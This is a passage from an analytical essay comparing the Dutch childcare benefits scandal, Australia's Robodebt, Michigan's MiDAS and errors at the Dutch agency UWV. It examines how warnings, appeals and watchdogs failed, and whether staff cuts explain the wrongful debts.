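The results of the checks seemed to support the managers' assumption. According to a presentation about another agency, De Parel, 87% of parents still had no entitlement after the office had assessed their objections. Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers in 2014, probably saw it. He told the inquiry that he had asked for a meeting because he had doubts about the case, and that he left convinced the parents were thoroughly malicious.

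But under the all-or-nothing approach, a parent could lose the whole entitlement over one unpaid part of the contribution. The 87% therefore combined fraud with mistakes, and nobody could tell from it how much was fraud. A project at the Ministry of Social Affairs had the same flaw. When it began in 2014, officials already knew that about 80% of childminding agencies had no timesheets, so checks were bound to find faults whether or not anyone had cheated.

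One result could have suggested to managers that CAF was finding little fraud. Its investigations of childcare agencies hardly ever led to criminal proceedings, although they often led the office to stop parents' benefits. The managers were reading weekly reports from CAF that contained phrases such as "Licence to disturb", and the director of the benefits office asked for more attention to their tone.

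### Where the warnings stopped

Concerns about the repayments reached ministers and senior managers several times. The House of Representatives inquiry traced what became of them:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Veld told Weekers that parents at one agency, De Appelbloesem, faced demands about as large as a normal year's salary | Weekers wanted to reclaim only their unpaid contributions, but agreed to full recovery after a court ruling |
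| August 2013 | Officials told Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, that full repayment was a very harsh penalty for parents who had not known the rules | Asscher asked for better information for parents and childcare businesses |
| February 2014 | Blokpoel raised the risk to innocent parents | Managers agreed to inform politicians, but the item eventually disappeared from their action list |
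| December 2014 | Tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, and Wiebes agreed to ring Asscher if the social affairs ministry refused | The ministry's officials refused in January 2015, nobody told Wiebes, and he did not ring |

In November 2014 Wiebes himself wrote in the margin of a memorandum that he did not see why parents had to repay everything. The managers of the benefits office had decided that September to reclaim proportionate amounts in such cases, and in February 2015 they decided to continue. The inquiry could not find out what happened to that decision.

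Ordinary repayments helped hide the problem. Asscher believed that 90% to 95% of the people with large debts had broken no rules and had just received too much in advance. Tamara van Ark, who took over responsibility for childcare in 2017, also regarded the many repayments as a normal part of the system. A minister could not tell from the repayment total alone which parents had underestimated their income and which had lost a year's benefit over a missing signature.

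The warnings also tended to concern one agency at a time, often one that officials had presented as a fraud case. Ministers later complained that the tax office had kept important information from them. They had an interest in saying so, but the inquiry found very little sign of officials' unease in the documents sent to ministers. It also found that ministers had not asked probing questions about the problem as a whole.

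The clearest warning came from Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser who had recently become the benefits office's technical coordinator. In November 2016, shortly after the National Ombudsman announced an investigation, the office's managers asked her to examine CAF 11. She sent them a memo on 13 March 2017, five days after the highest administrative court ruled against the office in one of the cases.

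Palmen concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly. It had started the investigation without work instructions, stopped about 300 people's benefits for an invalid reason and left objections unanswered for two years. She advised the managers to compensate the parents and review the office's procedures.

The next day, the managers discussed how to deal with the memorandum but not its content. It should have been filed with the minutes but was not. That spring, the office invited the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, to talk about a solution, but she found that it wanted more documents from her clients.

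Nobody told Wiebes about the memorandum. In September 2017 he told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

In June 2019, a colleague of Palmen's sent the memorandum to the new director of the benefits office. Officials mentioned it in a fact sheet for Menno Snel, Wiebes's successor, who discussed it briefly with them the next morning. They then prepared a new set of fact sheets that did not mention the memorandum. The director did not send Snel the memorandum itself because she thought the court ruling and the Ombudsman's report had made this unnecessary.

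Parliament received a copy of Palmen's memo in October 2020, without the most important passages. It got the full text on 4 December 2020, almost three years and nine months after she wrote it.

Palmen examined the evidence, recognised the fault and put it in writing. She told people with the power to act, but they were the managers responsible for the decisions she was criticising. The inquiry noted that the office's legal adviser was not in a position to give independent advice. If Palmen had also been able to report to someone outside the benefits office, her conclusions might have reached the minister in 2017.

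### Who counts as a victim?

Palmen is now the junior minister in charge of compensating the parents. The state had spent about €6.9 billion on the recovery programme by the end of 2025, according to the government's answers to MPs in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Just over €1.7 billion of this was basic compensation for the 43,753 recognised victims. About 60% of them received the minimum of €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the programme's budget at close to €12 billion.

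Many parents are still waiting for the rest of their money. By March 2026, about 19,000 had applied for compensation for further losses, and about 3,300 had received a settlement or decision. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. The foundation handling many of the claims was completing about 300 a month in September and would need to complete at least 675 a month, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

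The dispute over whether at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims is largely about old letters. A parent could qualify for compensation if the office had cut or stopped her benefit because she had not replied to a letter she never received. When officials designed the compensation rules in 2020, they assumed that the office's records of letters were incomplete. They could find copies only from 2017 onwards. If a parent said no letter had arrived and officials could not find a copy, they accepted her account.

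The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the junior minister to MPs, acknowledges that some staff raised doubts before 2024 that so many letters had gone missing. Each time, the organisation confirmed its policy or made only limited changes. In the summer of 2024 it learned of a register of letters sent and replies received, which the benefits office was still using. NL Times reports that government auditors examined the register and had no doubts about its accuracy.

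An entry in the register is not enough to determine whether a parent was a victim, because officials could also have wronged her by applying the rules too harshly or wrongly labelling her malicious or grossly negligent. Once assessors had accepted that a letter was missing, they did not look for other signs that the office had been biased against her, so they may have recognised a real victim for the wrong reason.

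If the newspaper NRC's sources are right about the 20,000, the state paid these parents at least €600 million, or about a third of the basic compensation. The ministry could estimate the true number by fully reassessing a random sample of cases, but this would mean examining some families' pasts yet again. The ministry does not intend to reclaim the money, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The law makes an exception for people who deliberately gave false information or should have known that they did not qualify.

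The number of people with a claim may still grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). Other parents suspect that the office wrongly labelled them malicious or grossly negligent, but they cannot see whether its systems contain the label. Also on 25 November, the highest administrative court ruled that the office must give more information in court when it refuses these parents compensation (Raad van State, 2026, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan 'Opzet/Grove Schuld'-kwalificatie*).

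## Why did appeals, complaints and watchdogs fail to stop the errors sooner?

People who received a wrong decision could object, complain to an ombudsman or go to a tribunal or court without waiting for the agency's own staff to notice the error. In March 2017 an Australian tribunal member ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. The same month, the highest Dutch administrative court ruled against the tax office over the way it had stopped payments in CAF 11. But the Australian government kept averaging income until November 2019, and Dutch officials kept reclaiming whole years of benefit until about the same time.

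### Why appeals give a distorted picture

Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 debt notices in a year and 20,000 are wrong. Of the people with a wrong notice, 2% appeal, and nobody else does. The agency upholds all 400 appeals and cancels those debts, but 19,600 people still have a wrong notice.

Suppose people appeal 400 of 100,000 decisions in a year, and forty officers share the appeals equally. Each officer sees only ten. One appeal involves a lost payslip and another a misspelt employer's name, so each looks like an exception. Their manager can truthfully report that 99.6% of decisions went unchallenged.

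If an agency sent only 800 wrong notices and half of the people affected appealed, it would have the same 400 appeals and the same 100% overturn rate.

People who appeal also differ from people who don't, because appealing takes time, evidence and a reason to think the effort is worthwhile. Glenn describes Mr J, whom Centrelink asked for A$92.28. He spent more than an hour and a half on three phone calls and then went to a Centrelink office, where the online system kept crashing. The department removed the debt once he told it what he had earned, but many people would have just paid.

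Averaging was also hard to spot. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed the tax office's figure online because it was the correct annual total, and received a debt of A$3,777.43. He suspected averaging and complained, and the department reduced the debt to zero. Someone who trusted the calculation would have had no reason to appeal, so an agency that relies on appeals to find errors is less likely to learn about those that look plausible.

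### Hundreds of rulings, one debt at a time

Robodebt recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers. First-tier hearings were private, the department did not attend and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second-tier hearing, which both had to attend and which usually led to a published decision.

In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the judge Kyrou (2024) reports that the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022. In about 114 others, it accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. So it decided against averaging about four times out of five.

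Terry Carney, a legal scholar who was then a member of the tribunal, made one of these decisions in March 2017. He required the department to answer questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and in its written reply it did not answer two of his questions or consider whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He ruled against Robodebt in four more cases that year, according to The Canberra Times.

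Each ruling settled only one person's debt, because a tribunal decision does not bind other cases as a court judgment does. Neither side had much reason to appeal. The recipient had won, and the department could keep the question out of a public hearing by giving up a single debt. If the 431 debts were as large as the average in the 2015 pilot, A$2,546, abandoning all of them would have cost about A$1.1 million, compared with the A$1.7 billion the government expected the whole budget package to save.

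The department's lawyers decided not to appeal because they found no legal error in the rulings. Yet the department kept averaging, on the grounds that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. These positions seem hard to reconcile. The May 2018 advice against one challenge gave a more candid reason, that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

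According to Kyrou, the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse rulings. The New Daily (2023) reports that Ms Bundy, who managed the appeals branch, had not read the 2017 ruling. She told the Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and although her staff had other work, six people each reading ten decisions per working day could have covered them all and counted how many rejected averaging.

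An outside body might also have counted the errors. The Administrative Review Council, which reviewed federal administrative law, lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the council would probably have called publicly for an end to the scheme, although it would first have needed to obtain the unpublished rulings.

### An ombudsman without the key documents

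The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017 and published a report three months later. From November 2016 to March 2017, the Ombudsman received 331 complaints about debts from the online system, according to its *Answers to Written Questions on Notice* (2017). In 2016, 126,571 people received a debt notice from the system, so even if each complaint came from a different one of them, fewer than three in a thousand complained.

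The department's own figures looked just as reassuring. It told Glenn that it had received complaints about less than 1% of its letters, but staff did not record every complaint. When Ms C wrote to a minister that she had lost her job because of the stress, the department apparently did not treat her email as a complaint. Glenn thought the number might be low because staff solved many problems by reassessing the debt, without recording that anyone had complained. If so, correcting mistakes this way reduced the number of complaints that managers saw.

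Glenn accepted that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. But five debts he lists as examples fell from a combined A$16,211 to A$1,210 after reassessment. These examples came from complaints, so they cannot show how common such mistakes were, but one debt was wrong even given the information the department had. Centrelink demanded A$5,874.53 from Ms H because its system treated her as having worked for one business all year. Centrelink had contacted that business almost six years earlier, in December 2010, and recorded its confirmation that she had left in November.

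Glenn also doubted whether the scheme was lawful. A draft of his report raised the question, but the final version did not, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). He told the Royal Commission that he should have referred the department to a tribunal.

Officials made it harder for the Ombudsman to determine whether averaging was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. Her department's first response left out the 2014 legal advice on averaging. The department later sent the advice but suggested that officials had since changed the proposal to address the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission found that this was false and that officials had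 deliberately withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have revealed this.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct, but did not refer her to prosecutors because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court. The Department of Human Services also withheld documents. The New Daily (2023) reports that Louise Macleod, a senior assistant ombudsman, first saw some of the department's emails about the scheme's possible illegality when she gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

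The missing documents are only part of the explanation, since Glenn had doubts without them and could have published those doubts. The Royal Commission concluded that his investigation "did more harm than good" because it gave the scheme's supporters a defence against criticism, according to The Canberra Times. The Commission also criticised his report for being unclear and for not commenting on legality. Nine years after the report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission still summarised it as finding that the online system complied with the law.

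In April 2019, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported "significant progress" on the office's earlier recommendations and added four more about how the department communicated with recipients. The office began another investigation only after the government had stopped relying on averaging that November.

### What the 20% figure could not show

Critics treated the share of people who turned out to owe nothing, about 20%, as Robodebt's error rate. Glenn objected that a letter asking about a mismatch was not yet a debt. The results of the old manual process also reassured him. Under that process, the share of mismatches that led to no debt had risen from 17% in 2007–08 to 25.5% in 2009–10.

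But the two processes handled different cases. Officers had picked only the riskiest mismatches, while the online system was meant to work through all the rest. Glenn himself noted that the department had dealt with higher-risk cases first, so the full rollout might include more mismatches that were not debts. If so, a process as careful as the old one should have cleared a larger share of people, and an unchanged 20% could be a sign that Robodebt was clearing too few.

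The figure also depended on how easily people could prove they owed nothing. In a hypothetical example, three agencies each write to 1,000 people and issue a debt to everyone who owes nothing but fails to prove it.

| | People who owe nothing | People who prove it | Share cleared | False debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 200 | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| Agency B | 500 | 200 | 20% | 300 |
| Agency C | 500 | 100 | 10% | 400 |

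Agencies A and B both report that the share cleared is 20%, although B has issued 300 false debts and A none. Agency C reports a lower share because few people can work out how to use its website. Anyone who mistook the share cleared for an error rate would think C was the most accurate of the three.

Finding out which of these agencies Robodebt resembled required checking the debts of people who had not cleared themselves. When Glenn asked how many debts were likely to be too high or too low, the department replied that it had done no modelling. He suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied to the first letter, but he published his conclusion about accuracy without the results of such a test. The critics had no better figure, and the tribunal heard only from people who appealed.

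### A Dutch court that agreed with the tax office

Dutch parents who disagreed with a decision first had to file an objection with the benefits office itself. The House of Representatives inquiry found that the office handled objections slowly and did not keep them independent of the official who had made the original decision. Parents normally needed an answer before they could go to court, so when the office left an objection unanswered for two years, it also delayed court review.

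The National Ombudsman warned in 2013 that government debt collection was harming vulnerable people, and in 2015 that the benefits office was failing to consider individual circumstances. In August 2017 he reported that the office had treated 232 families in CAF 11 unfairly and disproportionately harshly, and had taken far too long to handle their objections.

Menno Snel, who became the responsible minister that October, thought the problem was confined to CAF 11. His officials told him that the investigation had begun for good reasons and that in 2016 the office had changed how it stopped benefits. Parents found to be entitled received an apology and could claim damages individually. Snel did not ask whether the same thing had happened to clients of other childcare agencies. The 232 families looked like an exception, just as the 400 appeals did in the invented agency.

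The Australian tribunal had mostly rejected averaging, but its rulings had no effect on other cases. In the Netherlands, the courts offered parents little help. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, had great influence and used it to support full repayment. The benefits office had asked the courts to confirm its strict approach, and once the Council of State did, officials treated its rulings as proof that the law left them no choice. Some lower courts interpreted the law more leniently, but the Council of State overruled them.

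An agency could have learned very little from a low overturn rate in those years. A mother who appealed after the office reclaimed €10,000 over a missing €100 would probably have lost, and the decision would have been counted as correct in the statistics. Publishing more rulings might have exposed Robodebt, but it would only have strengthened the Dutch position.

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the law allowed the tax office to decide how much to reclaim, and that the office had to avoid disproportionate harm. In 2021 it acknowledged that it had failed to give parents the protection they could expect and had long overlooked the systemic failures at the tax office.

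Parliament was a poor safeguard too, partly because it had helped to create the problem. In 2004 the advisory department of the same Council of State had recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The government refused, and parliament did not insist. After the Bulgarian fraud of 2013, both chambers unanimously passed a tougher law against benefit fraud within about six months, and many MPs wanted even stricter rules. The Council of State had warned that such haste could prevent proper scrutiny.

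Ministers also gave MPs incomplete, inaccurate or late information. A few MPs kept asking questions anyway, and the 2020 inquiry uncovered much of what had happened, but its terms of reference did not cover the House's own role.

### How the schemes ended

Averaging ended when the argument moved from the tribunal to a court. Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where a judgment would be public and would bind the department. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government stopped relying solely on averaged income in November. On 27 November the court declared, with both sides' agreement, that averaged tax data could not establish Amato's debt. Kyrou dates the end of the whole scheme to June 2020.

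In the Netherlands, pressure from MPs, judges and outside investigators grew during 2019. In March, Snel began to doubt that CAF 11 was an isolated case. In June, he and the head of the Tax Administration realised that officials had wrongly viewed the parents as potential fraudsters. On 9 October, two weeks before the Council of State reversed its position, Snel and Tamara van Ark decided to work out a system of proportionate repayments. The tax office kept using forced collection against parents in other CAF cases until early November, when Snel suspended it because the House insisted. Proportionate repayment took effect on 25 December.

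The detection delay depends on which fault one counts:

| Fault | First wrong decisions | Ruling against it | Top officials or ministers recognise it | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging in Robodebt | April 2015 | March 2017 | November 2019 | 4 years 7 months |
| Treating CAF 11 parents as suspects | April 2014 | March 2017 | June 2019 | 5 years 2 months |
| Full repayment of childcare benefit | 2009 or soon after | October 2019 | October 2019 | About 10 years |

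For Robodebt, 32 of the 55 months of delay came after Carney's first ruling. For CAF 11, 27 of the 62 months came after the court's decision. Quicker appeals could have shortened only the delay before each ruling, because the governments did not act on the rulings against them.

The date when demanding full repayment became a fault is the most debatable, because the highest court regarded the practice as lawful until October 2019. If it became a fault only when the court changed its position, there was hardly any delay in stopping it, although parents had been losing whole years of benefit for about a decade.

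## Were staff cuts the cause?

In March 2017 Nadine Flood, who led Australia's main public service union, told a Senate committee that repeated budget cuts had removed 5,000 jobs from the Department of Human Services. Crikey (2017) reports her view that the decision to remove staff from the debt notice process was "absolutely based on the desire to save money".

There is good evidence that the department shed thousands of jobs and that it automated debts to save money. But the job losses could have caused the wrong debts only if the department lacked the staff to check debts and extra staff could have corrected the errors they found. The evidence for these two conditions is much weaker.

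### How many people the departments lost

In June 2010 the Department of Human Services had 37,528 permanent employees. Five years later, as Robodebt began, it had 31,094, or 17% fewer. Intermedium, an Australian market research firm, reports that a Senate committee was told average staffing had fallen by 4,600 since 2011–12, which is close to Flood's figure.

Total staff at the Department of Human Services fell by 1,771 between June 2012 and April 2013, but the department recorded only 392 voluntary redundancies in that time. The others retired, moved elsewhere or reached the end of a contract, and an agency that shrinks this way has little control over which skills it loses.

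The Department of Human Services counted departures by grade. Between mid-September 2015 and the end of January 2016, while officers were raising averaged debts by hand, 999 permanent employees left. The department reported that 382 of them came from the two executive levels or the grade just below. That is a substantial loss of senior people, but their grades do not show whether they knew benefit law or did unrelated work, such as managing office leases.

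The number of compliance staff is more relevant, because they checked whether people had received the right benefit. The figures below combine the department's count of permanent employees with the compliance staff count from the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of selected fraud prevention and compliance Budget measures*.

| 30 June | Permanent employees, whole department | Centrelink compliance staff (full-time equivalent) |
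|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 33,868 | 2,349 |
| 2014 | 32,403 | 1,807 |
| 2015 | 31,094 | 1,996 |
| 2016 | No comparable figure | 2,317 |

Compliance lost 542 positions, almost a quarter of its staff, in the year before officials began to design Robodebt. The shortage may well have made automation more attractive. But by June 2016, the month before the software took over, Compliance had regained nearly all of the positions.

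Compliance staffing then kept growing. The Australian National Audit Office's *Human Services’ compliance strategies* reports an average of 1,682 people in 2015–16 and 2,540 in 2017–18, an increase of 51%. Part of the increase may come from a change in counting, since only the 2017–18 figure includes agency workers. The number of staff assigned to savings measures such as Robodebt more than tripled, from 536 to 1,852, partly because many recipients wanted help from a person. The number doing ordinary compliance work fell from 1,146 to 688.

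So the department was adding compliance staff for much of the time that it was sending out averaged debts. Neither audit separately counts the officers who examined individual cases, so these figures can't show how many case reviewers Robodebt had. Even the number of jobs lost at Centrelink is unknown. When a senator asked how many of 1,188 lost positions had been there, the Department of Human Services' *Answer to Question on Notice* (2017) said that the department had stopped treating Centrelink as a separate entity in 2011.

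There are even fewer figures for the Dutch case. In its 2024 inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that agencies had made significant cuts over many years because the government believed this would do no harm. The government left the agencies to decide where to cut, and service got worse. The inquiry's summary does not give the size of the cuts or the number of caseworkers who handled childcare benefit.

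In another part of the Dutch Tax Administration, software found about a million potential errors a year in tax returns, and inspectors had time to check about 350,000 of them, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019). The number of checks depended on how many staff were available, and the administration did not weigh the cost of hiring more against the extra tax they would bring in. The Tax Administration lost more experienced people than planned through a voluntary departure scheme in 2016. But by then officials had been demanding full repayment of childcare benefit for years, and the payments in CAF 11 had stopped in 2014.

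### Would more reviewers have stopped Robodebt?

Suppose a proper review, with payroll records from the employer, takes an officer one working day, and an officer works 220 days a year. The 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17 would have needed around 3,560 officers, more than the department's entire compliance staff. The 542 positions lost in 2013–14 would have covered about 119,000 reviews, or 15% of the plan.

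Even without the staff cuts, the department would not have had enough officers to review every Robodebt case. It chose to run a huge scheme without officer review rather than a small one with it. If it had required payroll records before raising any debt, a shortage of officers would have led to a backlog of unexamined mismatches, as it had before 2015, and there would have been far fewer false debts.

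The cuts could still have delayed the department in discovering the fault. According to the Community and Public Sector Union (2019), more than 36 million calls to the department went unanswered in 2015–16. Many of these were probably repeat calls, and most had nothing to do with Robodebt, which was still small then. But a department that cannot answer all its calls will miss some from people who could tell it that a debt is wrong.

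There is also some evidence that the legal staff were overstretched. Annette Musolino, the department's former chief counsel, told the Royal Commission that officials did not pursue a further review of the scheme because the department was struggling with its workload, according to Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to ‘stretched resources’*. They discussed getting outside advice on whether averaging was legal, but decided against it because other reviews were under way.

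Musolino was explaining her own department's inaction, so her account needs some caution, though the National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated her and concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. A shortage of lawyers could explain why nobody finished a review. It is a less convincing explanation for the department missing the problem, because one of its lawyers, Mark Gladman, had noticed it. He recalled telling a colleague on 10 January 2017 that the argument for the scheme was "weak", according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

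The type of contract staff had may have mattered more than the number of staff. The Community and Public Sector Union's *APS Capability* claims that the agency turned to insecure workers when permanent staff objected that Robodebt was unlawful. The union has an interest in making this argument, and the number of agency workers does not prove why they were hired. But someone on a short contract might understandably be slower to accuse an employer of breaking the law.

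Most of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern legal advice, honesty towards Cabinet and the Ombudsman, and ways for staff to be heard. The Commission also asked for more social workers and more face-to-face help, but none of its recommendations sets a minimum number of case reviewers.

### Reviewers who had to pay for themselves

Savings targets are a strong alternative explanation, partly because they also determined how the department hired its reviewers. Between 2012–13 and 2015–16, the government gave the department A$290.5 million for seven compliance measures, and the department promised A$2.1 billion in savings in return, about seven times the funding. In December 2016, when public criticism of Robodebt was already loud, the government announced another A$498 million and expected net savings of A$3.7 billion.

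More reviewers hired on these terms would have been under pressure to find debts. Human help also seems to have been expensive. The department calculated that it got back A$4.80 for every dollar spent on all Centrelink compliance and fraud work in 2016–17. The return fell to A$2.54 the following year, when the department had many more people working on savings measures. Other things changed as well, so the extra staff may account for only part of the drop.

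The Australian National Audit Office found that the department gave its minister unreliable figures for the savings achieved and, for most of the seven measures, had no system for tracking how much debt it recovered. The department rejected the auditors' main conclusions, saying it had beaten its savings target for the measures by 26.7%.

In the Netherlands, the inquiry found that budget cuts had helped to create a similar incentive. Agencies began to justify spending with "business cases", which compared the cost of an activity with the money it would bring in. They might not have needed these with larger budgets. Recovered benefits counted as income, which encouraged officials "to look for more fraud, even where none existed". This seems to me the best argument for blaming cuts in the Dutch scandal, although it concerns officials' reasons for checking parents and has little to do with a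 shortage of staff to review the work.

Harsh rules explain the damage better than staff cuts do. Suppose caseworkers open 10,000 childcare files and find a missing signature or unpaid contribution in 800. If a family loses a whole year's benefit for each fault, twice as many caseworkers would open 20,000 files and 1,600 families would lose the benefit. Extra reviewers would have helped only if they had been allowed to treat small mistakes leniently. The Dutch House of Representatives traced some of the errors in the legislation back almost two decades and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. Hiring more caseworkers would not have corrected the law or changed how judges interpreted it.

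### What officials were afraid to say

The Royal Commission asked Andrew Podger, a former head of the Australian Public Service Commission, for an expert opinion on what had gone wrong. His *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* covers capability, by which he means policy advice, administrative experience, project management and an understanding of the law. He also examines the budget process, the split between the two departments and the relationship between officials and ministers.

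Press coverage concentrated on the public service's loss of independence. Bajkowski (2023), in *Podger report to robodebt royal commission slams loss of APS independence*, reports Podger's warning that senior officials had become too close to ministers and that decisions were suffering. Johnson (2023), in *Robodebt shows just how far APS independence has been eroded, says Podger*, reports that too many department heads were afraid to give ministers unwelcome advice.

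Losing expertise makes such fear worse, because an official who is unsure of the law is easier to overrule. But several officials involved in Robodebt knew enough to object. According to The Mandarin, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations as early as 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. Ten more people like her would have raised more objections, which might have been harder to ignore, but adding them would not have given any of them the power to stop the proposal.

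The sociologist Paul Henman denies that Robodebt was a failure of technology. Carney places him among the researchers who blame an "overly responsive" public service, a phrase Henman takes from Podger. The Australian Public Service Commission instead blamed "a relatively small number of public servants" who made poor decisions and lacked the courage and curiosity to question them. Its investigation found that 12 officials had breached the code of conduct, including two successive heads of the department, according to SBS. Since the failure continued after the department changed heads, it is hard to explain it by the character of a few people.

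Concealment is the explanation that depends least on staff numbers, because extra case reviewers would have had no say in what ministers or the Ombudsman read. Ministers considered Robodebt as part of one of 51 social services proposals for the 2015 budget, from a document that left out averaging and the legal objection to it. In 2017, officials obtained a new legal opinion more favourable to the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission recounts that the Royal Commission found this advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure. In its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

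But reviewers leave records. If officers had checked a few thousand averaged debts against payslips and recorded the results, an auditor or a court could have demanded those results, and it would have been much harder to claim that averaging was a harmless technicality.

The department may instead have preferred not to know. The sociologist Robert van Krieken describes Robodebt as a case of organised ignorance, in which managers benefit from lacking information that would oblige them to act. This is hard to distinguish from a staff shortage, because an overworked department and an evasive one can both leave a question unanswered.

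One way to test whether staff cuts were the cause is to look at how much staff time a check would have taken. A department that is short of people should first drop the checks that take the most time and keep the quick ones. Robodebt's managers also did without a quick one, a check of a few hundred debts, in a department with about 30,000 employees. The department already had a suitable method. According to the Australian National Audit Office, it surveyed a random sample of recipients each year to see whether their payments were accurate, and used the results to decide which risks to pursue.

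That supports van Krieken's argument, but not everyone involved was ignorant. A preference for not knowing is a better explanation for why managers left tribunal rulings unread than for why people withheld documents.

### A computer accuses people of fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency has made decisions both with and without staff, so the two can be roughly compared. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' information with employers' records and could issue fraud findings by itself. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit.

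The state later re-examined the fraud findings issued up to August 2015. It reversed about 85% of the roughly 40,000 that the software had made alone, and 44% of the roughly 22,600 in which an employee had played some part. The 93% figure that people usually quote for the software-only findings comes from an earlier review of only some of them.

Staff involvement may explain some of the difference between 85% and 44%, but employees may also have received different kinds of cases, such as those with clearer evidence. Even if staff involvement explains the whole difference, employees were still involved in about 10,000 findings that the state later reversed. The software had flagged these cases as suspected fraud before anyone looked at them, and a person who only confirms such a finding adds little protection.

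Accounts of MiDAS often mention heavy layoffs at the agency around the time of its launch. But agency-wide layoffs do not show how many fraud reviewers were lost, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the damage was due to missing staff. The state had also allowed the software to accuse people without review. Under that rule, the agency would have sent out the same automatic accusations even with plenty of investigators.

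### Wrong decisions by people in the Netherlands

At UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, doctors and employment specialists judge how far people claiming incapacity benefit can still work, and other staff calculate the payment from the claimant's previous wages. Staff do much of this work manually, across many old computer systems.

UWV estimated that it had paid 32,770 people too much or too little between 2020 and 2024. In December 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that this estimate was probably realistic, and added that about 400 people had wrongly received no benefit and 1,600 had wrongly received one. UWV handled 252,000 new claims in those years. If all 32,770 errors came from these claims, about one new claim in eight led to a wrong payment.

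The auditors gave four reasons for the increase in errors: staff were working from home during the pandemic, they had less time for training and induction, the calculation of daily wages had changed, and UWV was doing fewer quality checks. Assessors were still deciding the claims, but UWV had cut back on the checks that would have shown managers how often assessors were wrong.

The files also made checking difficult. About a quarter of the assessment reports did not allow a second doctor to verify whether the first doctor's assessment was correct.

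UWV's staff shortage probably contributed to the errors. There were too few insurance doctors for such a complicated scheme, and people waited a long time for an assessment. Managers and the ministry concentrated on reducing the queue and gave too little attention to whether payments were right. So a backlog caused by a staff shortage is only safe if managers don't lower standards to clear it.

The minister and UWV had agreed that nearly 100% of these benefits would be correct, and reports of high financial regularity made errors seem rare. The auditors concluded that the agreement had created a false sense of security. UWV took action at the end of 2024, after media coverage of the problem, but the auditors saw no evidence that its measures would reduce errors to an acceptable level.

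A staff shortage is now slowing the correction of wrong payments. UWV is rechecking only the wages used in 43,000 claims it selected by risk, because it lacks the staff to check all 252,000 for every kind of error. Some people whose payments are wrong may therefore never hear about it, even though the agency knows the problem exists.

### What four failures can prove

Robodebt, the childcare benefits scandal, MiDAS and UWV are well known because they went wrong. Public inquiries do not examine agencies that cut their staff and kept making good decisions, so nobody can calculate from the scandals alone how dangerous cuts are.

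Suppose that ten out of 1,000 agencies had a scandal, and eight of the ten had cut their review staff. Those ten cases alone can't show whether cuts were associated with a higher risk, because that depends on how many agencies without scandals also made cuts. If 800 of the 1,000 agencies made cuts, 1% of them had a scandal, the same rate as among the 200 that did not. If only 200 made cuts, 4% of them had a scandal, compared with 0.25% of the rest, so the rate was sixteen times as high among agencies that made cuts.

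The staff cuts could have preceded the scandal by coincidence. Average civilian staffing across the Australian government fell by about 9% between 2011–12 and 2014–15, according to the Australian Government's *Staffing of Agencies*. Cuts were so widespread that almost any Australian scandal of the period would have followed some.

Researchers who study legal challenges to algorithms have the same difficulty. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 disputes, of which 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while people who obtained none won one of 11. Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reached the sample, and does not claim that giving everyone the evidence would produce the same success rate.

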